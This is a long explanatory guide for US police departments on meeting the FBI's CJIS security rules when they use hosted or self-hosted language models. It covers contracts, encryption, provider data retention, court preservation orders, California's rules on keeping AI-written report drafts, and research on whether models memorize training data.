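The FBI created the cloud matrix to divide responsibility for security between agencies and providers. It has a row for each requirement and a column for each of three types of cloud service. With infrastructure as a service, the agency rents machines and installs its own software. With platform as a service, it builds on tools that the provider runs, and with software as a service, it uses a finished application. A chatbot with a login page belongs in the software column. A model that a department's own programs call through an API fits the platform column best, and downloadable weights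 run on rented machines fit the infrastructure column. The matrix has no separate column for AI, so these placements are judgments.

Each cell names who has the technical ability to meet the requirement: the agency, the provider, both, or the FBI and the state. The agency remains accountable in every case. Many cells for newer requirements are marked "TBD" because the FBI has not yet assigned those requirements. These rows come from version 6.0.

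| Requirement | Infrastructure | Platform | Software | Penalties now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manage changes to a provider's services | Agency | Agency | Agency | Yes |
| Encrypt stored CJI | Both | Provider | Provider | Yes |
| Install security updates | Both | Provider | Provider | Yes |
| Control encryption keys | TBD | TBD | TBD | Yes |
| Stop data leaking through shared hardware | TBD | TBD | TBD | Yes |
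| Scan for vulnerabilities | TBD | TBD | TBD | Yes |
| Bind and audit outside providers | TBD | TBD | TBD | From October 2027 |

The three rows that combine "TBD" with a "Yes" are awkward. An agency can already face penalties over its encryption keys, for example, although the FBI has not decided who can manage them. The requirement partly settles this by putting the creation, storage and destruction of keys under the agency's control. The wording on shared hardware does not settle who is responsible. Providers commonly run many customers' prompts on the same processors at once, and only the provider can keep them apart.

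Departments should fill in these cells themselves rather than wait for the FBI. A department can copy the matrix, put a company's name in every "TBD" cell, and attach the copy to the contract. The copy will also need more columns, because the FBI's version covers one provider and a hosted model may involve three.

### Who signs what

Suppose a sheriff's office buys report-writing software from a small firm. The firm sends each draft to a model company's API, and the model company runs its models on a large cloud company's machines. The sheriff pays the software firm, which pays the model company, which pays the cloud company. All three companies may handle the text of a burglary report.

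The main document is the *Federal Bureau of Investigation Criminal Justice Information Services Security Addendum*, a standard text that only the FBI can change. Under its terms, each contractor employee covered by the agreement signs an acknowledgment, and the agency keeps the signed copies for auditors. The contractor must also follow every later version of the policy, so the software firm took on version 6.1's changes without signing anything new.

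Texas offers agencies a rule of thumb for deciding who signs: "follow the money". The rule covers the software firm, because the sheriff pays it. It gives little guidance on the model company, which has no contract with the sheriff but can read every prompt.

Minnesota's policy is more useful here. It tells agencies to review any cloud services that a vendor uses in its own product, and it requires fingerprint checks and training for vendor employees who can see unencrypted CJI. Since August 2025 it has also had a section on AI. A product with an AI component must go through the state's vendor screening before it connects to the Bureau's systems. This requirement would cover the sheriff's software if it draws on state records.

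In Minnesota, Amazon works with agencies and vendors to set up encryption so that none of its employees can read CJI. The Bureau says Amazon therefore needs neither a Security Addendum nor background checks for its staff. This reasoning works for storage, because a company can keep an encrypted file without opening it. It is much harder to apply to a language model on Amazon's machines, which has to work on readable text. A department should ask its CJIS Systems Agency whether an exemption for stored files also covers Bedrock, rather than assume it does.

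Before signing, the sheriff should get these from the software firm:

1. The names of the model company and the cloud company, and the exact service it uses from each.
2. For each company, either a signed Security Addendum or written evidence that its staff cannot read the prompts.
3. A promise not to switch to another model company or cloud without the sheriff's agreement.

A small firm may be unable to deliver the second item because it has little bargaining power over a model company. A sheriff who insists on that item may find that few products qualify.

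Auditing the chain is even harder. Version 6.0 requires audits of outside providers with access to the system at least every three years, along with the authority to inspect their facilities unannounced. A county sheriff won't inspect an Amazon data center, but the FBI allows one state to share its audit of a contractor's facility with another. Google Cloud describes how Florida's state police agency audited the company's facilities around the country, and in practice departments will depend on audits like Florida's. This favors large cloud companies that states have already audited over newer model companies that they have not.

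### Encryption and the readable prompt

CJI needs protection in transit over a network, at rest on a disk, and in use, while a computer processes it. The FBI's encryption requirements refer to the first two states. According to the California Department of Justice, version 6.1's move from 128-bit to 256-bit keys applies to data in transit and to stored data in certified encryption modules.

Longer encryption keys are a reasonable precaution, but they do little to protect prompts sent to a hosted model. Even a 128-bit key is too long to guess by trying every possibility. Prompts remain vulnerable because the model can only process them in readable form, whatever the key length.

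Microsoft's February instructions recommend key storage that meets FIPS 140-2, an older federal standard for encryption modules. The FBI's version 6.0 document allows FIPS 140-2 certificates only through September 21, 2026. A department that followed the instructions and set up its keys in the spring should check that its key storage equipment now has a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the newer standard.

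If a department holds its own encryption keys, cloud company staff who copy a disk get only encrypted text, and the department can cut off access to its stored data by withdrawing the key. But Microsoft says in the same post that once an application decrypts CJI, customer-held keys no longer protect it from someone who inspects the machine's memory or diagnostic data.

Microsoft has given two answers on whether a department must encrypt CJI in use on Azure Commercial. Its older page advises that a department running CJI on rented machines must do so. That advice relies on FBI cloud guidance, which requires screening and training for cloud staff who can access an environment where CJI is decrypted. *HOWTO Implement FBI CJIS 6.0 auditable configurations of Azure Commercial Cloud* (2026) records that Microsoft has since clarified its newer guidance. Since March 19, 2026, the company has treated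 encryption in use as optional and said that customer-held keys satisfy the policy.

For hosted models, the older advice is more convincing. The newer position works well when the cloud mainly stores CJI, or when the department's own software does the decrypting and few people have access to it. A hosted model decrypts CJI on every request, in the memory of machines that the provider administers. An administrator with access to that memory can read the CJI even if the customer holds the keys. A department that wants to rely only on its own keys in a commercial cloud should get its state's agreement in writing. Otherwise it needs a service whose staff have passed the checks, or one that prevents administrators from reading the memory.

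In confidential computing, the processor sets aside a protected area of memory, encrypts everything in it, and decrypts data only inside the chip. Before any CJI arrives, the machine produces a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. The department's key service checks the statement against the approved version and releases the key only if they match. An administrator who inspects the machine from outside sees only encrypted data. For a language model, this protection must also cover the specialized processors that do most of the computation and their connection to the main processor.

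Confidential computing is a partial remedy because the software inside the protected area can still read the prompt. It does not stop the provider's program from writing prompts to an ordinary log or forwarding flagged ones for abuse review. The department also has to trust the chip maker, and someone has to check that the signed statement contains what it should. Few police departments have anyone who could do that, so most would have to rely on one vendor to check another.

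Confidential machines cost more, and encrypting data on its way to and from the specialized processors adds delay to each request. Microsoft's walkthrough gives no figures for the added price or delay. Google's 20% surcharge applies to its CJIS package as a whole, in which confidential machines are an optional setting. A department considering them should time a few dozen typical reports with and without them.

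### When the provider changes the model

Under a long-standing rule, the agency must manage any change to a provider's services and weigh the risk according to how critical the data and the system are. The rule carries penalties, and the matrix assigns this duty to the agency in every column. Under a newer requirement, which does not yet carry penalties, the agency must make developers implement only changes that the agency has approved.

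OpenAI's FedRAMP API offers only the latest family of models. Customers can choose a dated version that doesn't change, but they lose access to it when OpenAI retires the family. New models can also reach a whole workforce at once. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that several of OpenAI's 5.6 models became available to all staff of the federal health department in late July.

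Anthropic's arrangement fits the rule better. Claude for Government typically receives new models shortly after their commercial release, but the customer's administrators choose which ones each user can access, so a department can test a new model with two sergeants before giving it to anyone else. In AWS GovCloud, Amazon authorizes each model separately, so new ones arrive more slowly. An early announcement, Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, listed only two available models. Neither arrangement lets a department keep an old model indefinitely.

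The more plausible reading of "manage" is that the agency needs advance notice of a change, a way to assess it, and the ability to refuse it or leave. Under the stricter reading, in which the agency must approve every change, almost no hosted model complies. The first reading also fits the instruction to weigh risk by impact. Replacing one model with another on the same machines, under the same contract, does not change who can see a suspect's name. The new model may summarize a witness statement more or less accurately, which matters a lot in court, but the CJIS rules mainly address a different kind of risk.

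New features deserve more scrutiny than new models. Web search, for example, can pass details from a prompt to another company. OpenAI's FedRAMP version of ChatGPT avoids this for now by searching stored copies of web pages. Google tells customers not to use its MCP servers, which connect models to other tools, with CJI unless Google says otherwise, because its CJIS controls do not keep the data in the US while the servers are processing it. A department's contract should require new features to be off until the department turns them on. It should also set a minimum notice period before the provider retires a model, long enough for the department to run a set of old reports through the replacement and have someone compare the results.

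### What self-hosting leaves to the agency

Running a model on the department's own server avoids many of these problems. The model company can't withdraw the model, because the department has a copy of the weights. If the server is in a secure room at the station, only people the department already screens can reach its memory. The FBI's encryption requirements for CJI apply outside physically secure locations, so having to process the prompt unencrypted is mostly no longer a problem.

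The advantage shrinks if the department puts the weights on rented cloud machines, because the cloud company's staff could again access the memory. If the city's IT department runs the server, the city must sign a management control agreement that leaves the police in charge of the criminal justice work.

The software is the bigger gap. By default, Ollama, a popular free program for running downloadable models, answers any request that reaches it, without a login. vLLM, another such program, does the same unless an administrator sets an access key, and a key shared by a whole records unit does not identify who sent a prompt. The CJIS policy requires multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a security key, and logs that the agency keeps for at least a year and reviews weekly. Neither program meets these requirements on its own. The department has to put the model behind a gateway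 that checks each user's identity and records each request, and block every other way of reaching the server.

A department that hosts its own model is also responsible for keeping the software updated. The FBI gives agencies 15 days to install a critical security update and 30 days for a serious one, while Minnesota allows only 7 days for critical flaws. Software for running models is new and changes quickly, so it needs frequent updates, which can break the gateway or change the model's output. Agencies must also replace components that their makers no longer support, or find support elsewhere. This rule clearly applies to the serving software. The state's CJIS office would have to decide whether a two-year-old set of weights counts as an unsupported component, and a department that chose self-hosting to keep one model indefinitely should ask first.

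## Limiting what the provider keeps, and keeping what the law requires

When a police department uses a hosted model, each prompt the provider stores is another copy of any criminal justice information (CJI) in it, and the department is responsible for that copy. The department also has to keep material for defendants, courts and public-records requests, and that material can include AI-written drafts. The safest arrangement is for the provider to delete everything and for the department to save its own copy of what the law requires.

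### What OpenAI stores, and for how long

OpenAI is a useful example because its products range from a free chatbot to an API with negotiated terms, and a federal court required it to keep data it had promised to delete for part of 2025. The table takes the chat terms from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) and the API terms from its developer documentation.

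| Service | Who controls how long content stays | What OpenAI does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | The officer | Keeps conversations until the officer deletes them, then removes them within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Business (formerly Team) | Each officer | Removes deleted conversations within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | The department's administrators | Removes deleted conversations within 30 days |
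| API, default terms | The department or its software vendor, partly | Keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days and some other content until someone deletes it |
| API, zero data retention | OpenAI must approve the customer | Keeps prompts and outputs out of its logs, with exceptions |

OpenAI can keep content for longer than these periods when the law requires it. It may also keep API logs for longer if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

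The Business plan is a poor choice for police because an officer could delete a draft that the department has to keep for a defendant. On the Enterprise plan, the department's administrators set the retention period for everyone.

With the API, storage depends on which functions the software uses. OpenAI's Responses function, which sends a prompt and returns an answer, stores the result for at least 30 days by default. Uploaded files, saved conversations, searchable document collections and batch jobs stay until someone deletes them, so a body-camera transcript that a report-writing firm uploads as a file and forgets will remain there indefinitely. If the firm only has OpenAI transcribe an officer's dictation, OpenAI keeps no log or copy of the request, but the text will usually go into a later prompt that OpenAI does log.

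OpenAI may also cache a prompt's intermediate results for up to 24 hours, as encrypted numbers on the machine that processed the prompt. An agency should treat these numbers as CJI, because CJI remains protected when its form changes.

OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats from its "systems" within 30 days. A contract should state that this includes backups, fault logs and subcontractors' copies. A department that gets OpenAI's models through Amazon's or Microsoft's government cloud is a customer of the cloud provider and needs that provider's retention terms instead.

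Like Minnesota, the FBI limits agencies to clouds in the US or Canada, and its rule covers stored CJI even if the data is encrypted. An OpenAI API project keeps content in the US only if the customer selects the US region, which adds 10% to the price of eligible models released since March 5, 2026. The setting covers prompts and outputs but not account details or usage statistics. A department that buys through a software firm should ask to see which region the firm selected.

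### What zero data retention leaves out

OpenAI's zero data retention option keeps prompts and outputs out of the abuse-monitoring logs. It also turns off the storage of responses, even if a program asks for it. A weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps prompts out of the logs but lets the customer use functions that store data. A vendor with only the weaker option could truthfully tell a department that its prompts stay out of the abuse logs, even while OpenAI was storing every response for a month.

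Even full zero data retention has gaps:

- **Stored functions.** Uploaded files, saved conversations, document collections and batch jobs are not eligible. OpenAI may store their contents even when the customer has zero data retention switched on.
- **The cache.** Cached prompts can still exist for up to 24 hours.
- **Flagged images.** If OpenAI's software detects possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review. Detectives who investigate these crimes should assume that any evidence photo they upload will leave a copy.
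- **Outside services.** If the model sends part of a prompt to another company's tool, that company's retention terms apply.
- **Derived data.** Abuse logs hold the scores that OpenAI's software gives each prompt as well as the prompt itself, and the zero data retention terms remove only customer content. The FBI requires agencies and providers to protect metadata derived from unencrypted CJI in the same way as CJI. A log entry showing that a department's prompt scored high for sexual violence could fall under that rule.

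OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers after written notice. It may then store the customer's content in encrypted logs that staff do not read unless the law requires it. It may instead keep the content that its software flags and let staff review it, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains why providers want to keep more data. Some misuse is visible only across several requests, for example when someone splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. The company acknowledges that customers had to accept retention for safety monitoring to use some recent frontier models.

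OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, leaves the content in storage that the customer controls. Software checks related requests together, and OpenAI staff see only the type and severity of a problem. This suits CJI much better than an ordinary abuse log, because the department or its vendor holds the text. But the customer has to set up and run the storage, so a small department would depend on its vendor for that.

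The contract should count the loss of zero data retention as a change in service and let the department stop sending CJI before the new terms begin. The department should also check the setting for its own project, because OpenAI lets a customer turn zero data retention on for its whole organization and off for a single project. A vendor's general assurance may therefore not apply to the software that the police use.

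### A court order that suspended deletion

In 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other news organizations brought similar cases. They argued that people used ChatGPT to read articles without paying and were more likely to delete those conversations to hide it. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes, refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI keep everything. On May 13, however, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to erase.

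The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and the API on its default terms. In a June filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that the reason for the order did not apply to the API, because API customers cannot choose which logs to delete. It also argued that the newspapers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on June 26, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

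Customers using ChatGPT Enterprise or the education version were exempt, as were API customers with zero data retention. Wang confirmed the Enterprise exemption at a hearing on May 27. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve for them.

OpenAI's ongoing preservation duty ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving the output of accounts linked to about 90 web domains, mostly news sites. The stipulation sets no date for deleting any of this. OpenAI describes what it still holds as limited user data from April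 to September 2025, accessible only to a small legal and security team.

If an officer pasted a burglary report into a free account in June 2025 and deleted it the same day, a copy therefore probably still exists. A police software firm that used the API on default terms that summer may have left many more copies. A department that was using a report-writing product at the time should ask the firm which API terms it had.

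The courts have also ordered OpenAI to hand over chats. One order covered a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of Enterprise, education, Business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Stein upheld that order in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

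A business contract alone did not protect customers from the preservation order, which covered both Team and the default API. The judge exempted Enterprise, but a judge in another case could decide differently. Zero data retention gives stronger protection because it leaves very little for a court to preserve.

Such an order can also cause a breach of an FBI rule that lets agencies store criminal history records for long periods only when the records are key to a case file or criminal record file. A copy in OpenAI's legal archive is not key to either, but neither the department nor OpenAI may delete it while the order lasts.

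### What police have to keep

The CJIS rules require a department to keep information, including what its systems produce, as other laws require. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must give the defense evidence that favors the accused, including evidence that only the police hold. A department that expects a federal civil suit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. State public-records laws add their own requirements, and they differ on whether they cover drafts.

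A police report is often the only written record of an arrest. Officers who testify long afterwards usually depend on it for the details, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains. If a model wrote the first draft, a defense lawyer may need to know which facts came from the officer and which from the model.

California has made this a legal duty for some AI-written reports. SB 524, signed in October 2025 and now California *Penal Code section 13663*, requires the following:

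1. The report names each AI program used and carries a prominent statement that AI wrote it fully or in part.
2. The officer signs it to confirm having reviewed it and that its facts are true.
3. The agency keeps the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. A first draft is the initial text that the AI produced on its own.
4. For the same length of time, the agency keeps an audit trail showing who used the AI and which video or audio footage went into the report.

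The third and fourth duties can last for decades in a serious case, far longer than the one-year minimum that the CJIS rules set for audit records. Under the law, a draft also does not count as the officer's statement, which should make it harder for a lawyer to attribute the model's unedited mistakes to the officer.

The argument for keeping drafts is based on due process. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, warned that police narratives often become the accepted truth even when they contain errors. This concern is greater for AI-written reports because officers do not reliably catch the errors in them.

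The Federation's memo describes experiments at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected prepared reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of these errors, including a false statement that the suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text and were not working on real cases, so trained officers may do better.

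A department should keep the AI's input as well as its first draft, even where the law does not clearly require it, because the draft alone does not always reveal an error. In another Carnegie Mellon test, the input recorded that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility and gave no reason, but the AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. SB 524 does not mention prompts. It requires an agency to identify the footage behind a report, and a court could decide that an officer's recorded dictation counts as audio footage.

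The law has two other gaps. An early version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft, according to the bill history published by CalMatters (2025), but the final law covers only the first. If an officer rejects the first draft and builds the report on a second, the law does not require the agency to keep the second. The law also applies only to AI that drafts narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. An officer who types notes into a chatbot and asks for a report seems to fall outside it, although a department is least likely to have any record in that case.

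Report-writing products work from typed notes, a spoken interview with the officer, or body-camera recordings. The officer then edits the AI's draft and signs it. If the software saves only the edited version, the first draft is lost. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* names Axon's Draft One as a product that the law covers. Before buying such a product, a California department should check that it saves the draft before the officer can change it and lets the department export the draft to its own records system. The duty to keep the draft falls on the agency, so the vendor does not need to keep a copy once the export is complete.

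### One prompt over a year

Suppose an officer in California dictates the report on Carl Voss, the invented burglary suspect, including the 2019 arrest that came from an FBI index, and a model turns the dictation into a narrative. The table tracks the copies on OpenAI's systems and in the department's files. It assumes that no court order or safety exception applies and that the officer leaves the chat in his history. In the two API rows, the department saves the first draft, as the law requires. Under default terms, the software firm also uploads the transcript as a file.

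| Terms | Copy | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 365 | Position under the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free account | Chat history | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breaks the CJIS rules from day 0, as the provider has no agreement with the agency |
| Free account | First draft in department files | No | No | No | Breaks SB 524 |
| API, default | Abuse-monitoring log | Yes | Due for deletion | No | Allowed if the contracts, staff checks and storage location meet the CJIS rules |
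| API, default | Uploaded transcript | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably breaks the limit on storing criminal history, since nobody needs this copy |
| API, default | First draft in department files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Satisfies SB 524 |
| API, zero data retention | Cached prompt | Up to 24 hours | No | No | Allowed on the same conditions, but the FBI's rule that agencies control encryption keys raises a question |
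| API, zero data retention | First draft in department files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Satisfies SB 524 |

The uploaded transcript is the easiest copy to overlook, because it outlasts the log by months and stays until the software firm deletes it. Even under zero data retention, the transcript would remain if the firm used the file function, so the department needs to know how the software sends its data.

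A court order changes the provider's rows but not the department's. If the officer had sent this prompt through the default API in June 2025, the log would still have existed on day 365. With zero data retention, OpenAI would have had no log to preserve.

### Applying the CJIS storage and disposal rules

The FBI's storage rules fit a provider's copies fairly well, because the same contract terms work for a stored prompt as for a database row. A contract can require encryption, storage in the permitted places, protection for derived metadata, and a deletion date for criminal history.

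The disposal rules are harder to apply because the FBI wrote them for physical media such as disks and paper. A disk must be overwritten at least three times or demagnetized before an agency discards it, gives up control of it or lets unauthorized people reuse it. Broken disks must be destroyed. The FBI also applies these methods to information that has reached the end of its retention period, and both rules already carry penalties. For a finished application, the FBI's cloud matrix lists the provider as able to dispose of that information.

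A provider that deletes one prompt keeps the disk in service and does not demagnetize it, because the disk holds other customers' data. Overwriting is also unreliable on solid-state drives, which often write new data elsewhere and leave the old data in place until the drive clears it.

Read literally, the rules would put almost every cloud service in violation each time it deleted a file. A more workable reading is that the provider must overwrite or destroy a disk when retiring it, and keep any leftover data encrypted until then. This reading fits the FBI's separate requirement to protect media until someone destroys or sanitizes it, but it fits less well with the rule on expired information, so a department should ask its state's CJIS Systems Agency to confirm it in writing.

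Destroying the encryption key is a better method for hosted data. If the department holds the only key to a stored copy, destroying that key makes the copy unreadable everywhere, including in backups. The FBI's media rule does not list key destruction as an approved method, so this also needs the state's agreement. The department should use separate keys for separate periods or groups of cases, so that erasing some drafts does not also destroy others it has to keep. Destroying the department's key does not erase logs that the provider encrypts with its own keys.

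### Checking that a deletion happened

A department can check some of this by asking the software firm to show the retention setting for the project that handles police data. The firm can also test the setting with harmless text by asking the API to store a response and then trying to retrieve it. Under zero data retention, OpenAI ignores the request to store, so the retrieval should fail. For stored files, the firm can list everything in the account and compare it with the cases that are still open.

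Customers cannot search abuse logs, backups or copies under a legal hold, so these checks do not cover them and the department depends on evidence from the provider. The contract should require a signed statement after each deletion that names the systems covered, the date backups expire and any content the provider kept under an exception. It should also require prompt notice of any court order that stops deletion, unless the law forbids such notice. A signed statement is weaker evidence than a test, but a false one gives the department grounds to end the contract and seek damages.

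An independent auditor can go further by searching the provider's logs and backups for a sample of deleted test prompts. Few departments could arrange this, since roughly three-quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers. State CJIS agencies are better placed to do it, and could add a deletion test to the facility audits they share with other states, so that a sheriff with ten deputies could rely on the result.

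## Keeping agency data out of model training

Deletion terms control how long a provider stores a prompt. If the provider has already trained a model on the text, the model may retain some of it after the stored copies are deleted. Police forces often give this as their main reason for warning staff against using chatbots. Their warnings usually exaggerate the risk, but a department can't undo training, so it needs a contract that prohibits training on its data.

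### From a chat window to another user's screen

An officer's text would have to pass through five steps to reach a stranger by way of a model:

1. **Collection.** The provider stores a conversation from an account whose terms allow training.
2. **Selection.** Software picks some of the stored conversations, removes duplicates and poor-quality text, and tries to strip out personal details. People may read and rate samples.
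3. **Training.** A program runs the text through a model and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that text, or the answers people rated highly, a little better.
4. **Release.** The provider puts the new model into service, often months later.
5. **Reproduction.** Somebody's prompt leads the new model to produce a passage or a fact from the officer's text.

Providers discard most text before training, but a model may train on the remaining text more than once, even if the provider collected it only once. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a model it trained with special privacy protection, describes a mixture of sources in which the same document could appear up to seven times. Google also filtered out certain personal information beforehand. Such filters catch phone numbers more easily than descriptions of what someone did, such as poisoning a neighbor's horses.

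Storing a conversation or using its contents within that conversation does not train the model, because neither changes the model's weights. Some chatbots also save notes about a user and add them to that user's later conversations. An officer who sees a suspect's name reappear a week later may think the model has learned it, when the service has only looked it up in the officer's own account.

A language model can't memorize most of its training data word for word, so the risk depends on which parts it does memorize. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models in the GPT family can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model's weights). That is 3.6 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, while a training set of 500 billion tokens (word fragments) is roughly 2,000 gigabytes of text. The researchers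 found that once a model's capacity is full, it memorizes less of the individual examples and relies more on general patterns.

### Experiments on memorization

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, in which a model's weights store a text in some form, from extraction, in which the model reproduces it. Some memorized text is never reproduced. The usual standard for proving extraction is a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can be coincidence.

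In 2021, according to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, could reproduce people's contact details from its training data. Later work established that larger models memorize more and that repeated text is more likely to be memorized. Those studies mostly examined finished models, so it was hard to tell whether a model could reproduce a sentence because it appeared often in the training data or because it was easy to guess.

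In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained their own models and planted texts in the training data. The texts included invented biographies, each with nine details such as a birthday and an email address, and real cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They randomly chose whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

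The researchers then ran attacks to identify which biographies a model had trained on. The table gives the best result from four attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model with the larger training set. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Copies of the biography in the training data | Chance that the attack ranked it above a biography the model had never seen |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 57% |
| 4 | 69% |
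| 16 | 90% |
| 64 | 100% |
| 256 | 100% |

A biography that appeared once in the training data left almost no detectable trace, but sixteen copies were enough for serious leakage. With the smaller training set, an attacker who already knew most of a person's details could pick out or fill in the missing one with nearly 100% accuracy, while an attacker who knew only the name did much worse. This matters for police records because the people most interested in a file, such as an ex-partner or a co-defendant, often know most of it already.

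Wei and colleagues also found what raises and lowers the risk:

- **Model size.** The larger model memorized texts after fewer repetitions.
- **Training set size.** The same number of copies left a weaker trace in the larger training set.
- **Timing.** When planted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model didn't memorize them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread throughout.
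- **Rewording.** Models that saw paraphrases of a biography, instead of exact copies, could still supply the details. At high repetition, the larger model answered name-only queries better after paraphrases than after exact copies.

Two of these findings raise concerns about chat data. Providers often train on conversations late, after a model has learned from the general web. An officer who asks for three rewrites of a report also leaves a conversation containing four versions of the same facts, which is the repetition described in the last item. Training sets for leading models are far larger than Hubble's, which lowers the risk of memorization, but the models are also far larger, which raises it.

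The risk is hardest to judge for facts that appear only once in training data. Hubble's biographies suggest very little risk, but its models did get better at some test questions after seeing them once. *Beyond Disclosure* lists rare or unique sequences, along with duplicated ones, among the things models tend to memorize, and a case number is a unique sequence. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work showing that word-for-word memorization doesn't necessarily predict whether someone can get the same information by asking ordinary questions. A sensible estimate is that a fact pasted once into one chat will almost certainly never come out of a model, but nobody can guarantee it.

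*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 32 languages for memorized personal data. The researchers took email addresses and phone numbers from a public training set and gave models the 100 tokens preceding each one. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. Most of these successes were guesses. The prompt often contained the person's name or employer, which was enough to work out the address, and many of the phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When less than half of the address could be read off the prompt, the success rate was close to zero.

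*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that even small models repeated personal information word for word, that larger ones did so more, and that phone numbers were much harder to recover than email addresses. Luo and colleagues' result is a reason to attribute some of that repetition to guesswork, but the concern remains for details that can't be guessed, such as the address of a foster home.

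*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the data's cutoff. Given the preceding text, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens in 7.54% of the first group and 1.84% of the second. It couldn't have memorized the second group, so about a quarter of the apparent leaks in the first were not memorization. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Wikipedia is widely copied, so the rate should be lower for a police report that appeared in one chat.

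Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted long passages, and in a few cases nearly whole books, from four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. Books are an extreme case because the best-known ones, unlike a witness statement, exist in many copies online.

A model can also memorize text that is impractical to extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, a model with downloadable weights, had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

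### Training on a small set of records

The risk is higher when a company fine-tunes a model, that is, continues training a finished model on a smaller, specialized set of texts. A police software firm might do this with old reports so that its product writes in the right format. The reports then make up most of the text in the last stage of training.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether models memorize patients' names from 26,306 hospital discharge summaries. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans, so the names appeared only in the input and never in the answers the models learned to give. They then gave each model the text before a name, plus the name's first letter. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, gave the right name 91 times after fine-tuning, compared with 25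 before. Both totals covered only 15 different names. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the count fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can make leaks more common, though it doesn't always, and keeping names out of the model's intended answers doesn't protect against them. How often a name was repeated explained less than a quarter of the variation in which names leaked, so a firm can't make old reports safe just by removing the people who appear most often.

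Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its earlier training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that after fine-tuning on one novelist's work, commercial models reproduced large parts of other authors' books. Cooper thinks the headline figures of 85% to 90% of a book are invalid, because they count matches of only five words and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. He accepts that the general effect is real and that some of the longest matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine. A chatbot's refusal to recite an agency's data therefore doesn't show that the data is gone from the model.

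A provider can limit memorization during training, as Google did with VaultGemma. Google used differential privacy, which caps the influence of any single training sequence and adds random noise. Including a given sequence can then raise the probability of any set of outcomes to at most *e*^ε times what it would be without that sequence, plus a tiny allowance δ. Google achieved an ε of 2, which makes the factor about 7.4. It tested about a million training samples and detected no memorization.

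The privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, so it weakens for a suspect who appears in thirty reports. The model is also much less capable than an ordinary Google model of the same size, scoring 11% on a trivia test where the ordinary model scored 40%. Google says the private model is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. The models that departments are likely to buy probably don't offer this protection.

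### What the providers' terms allow

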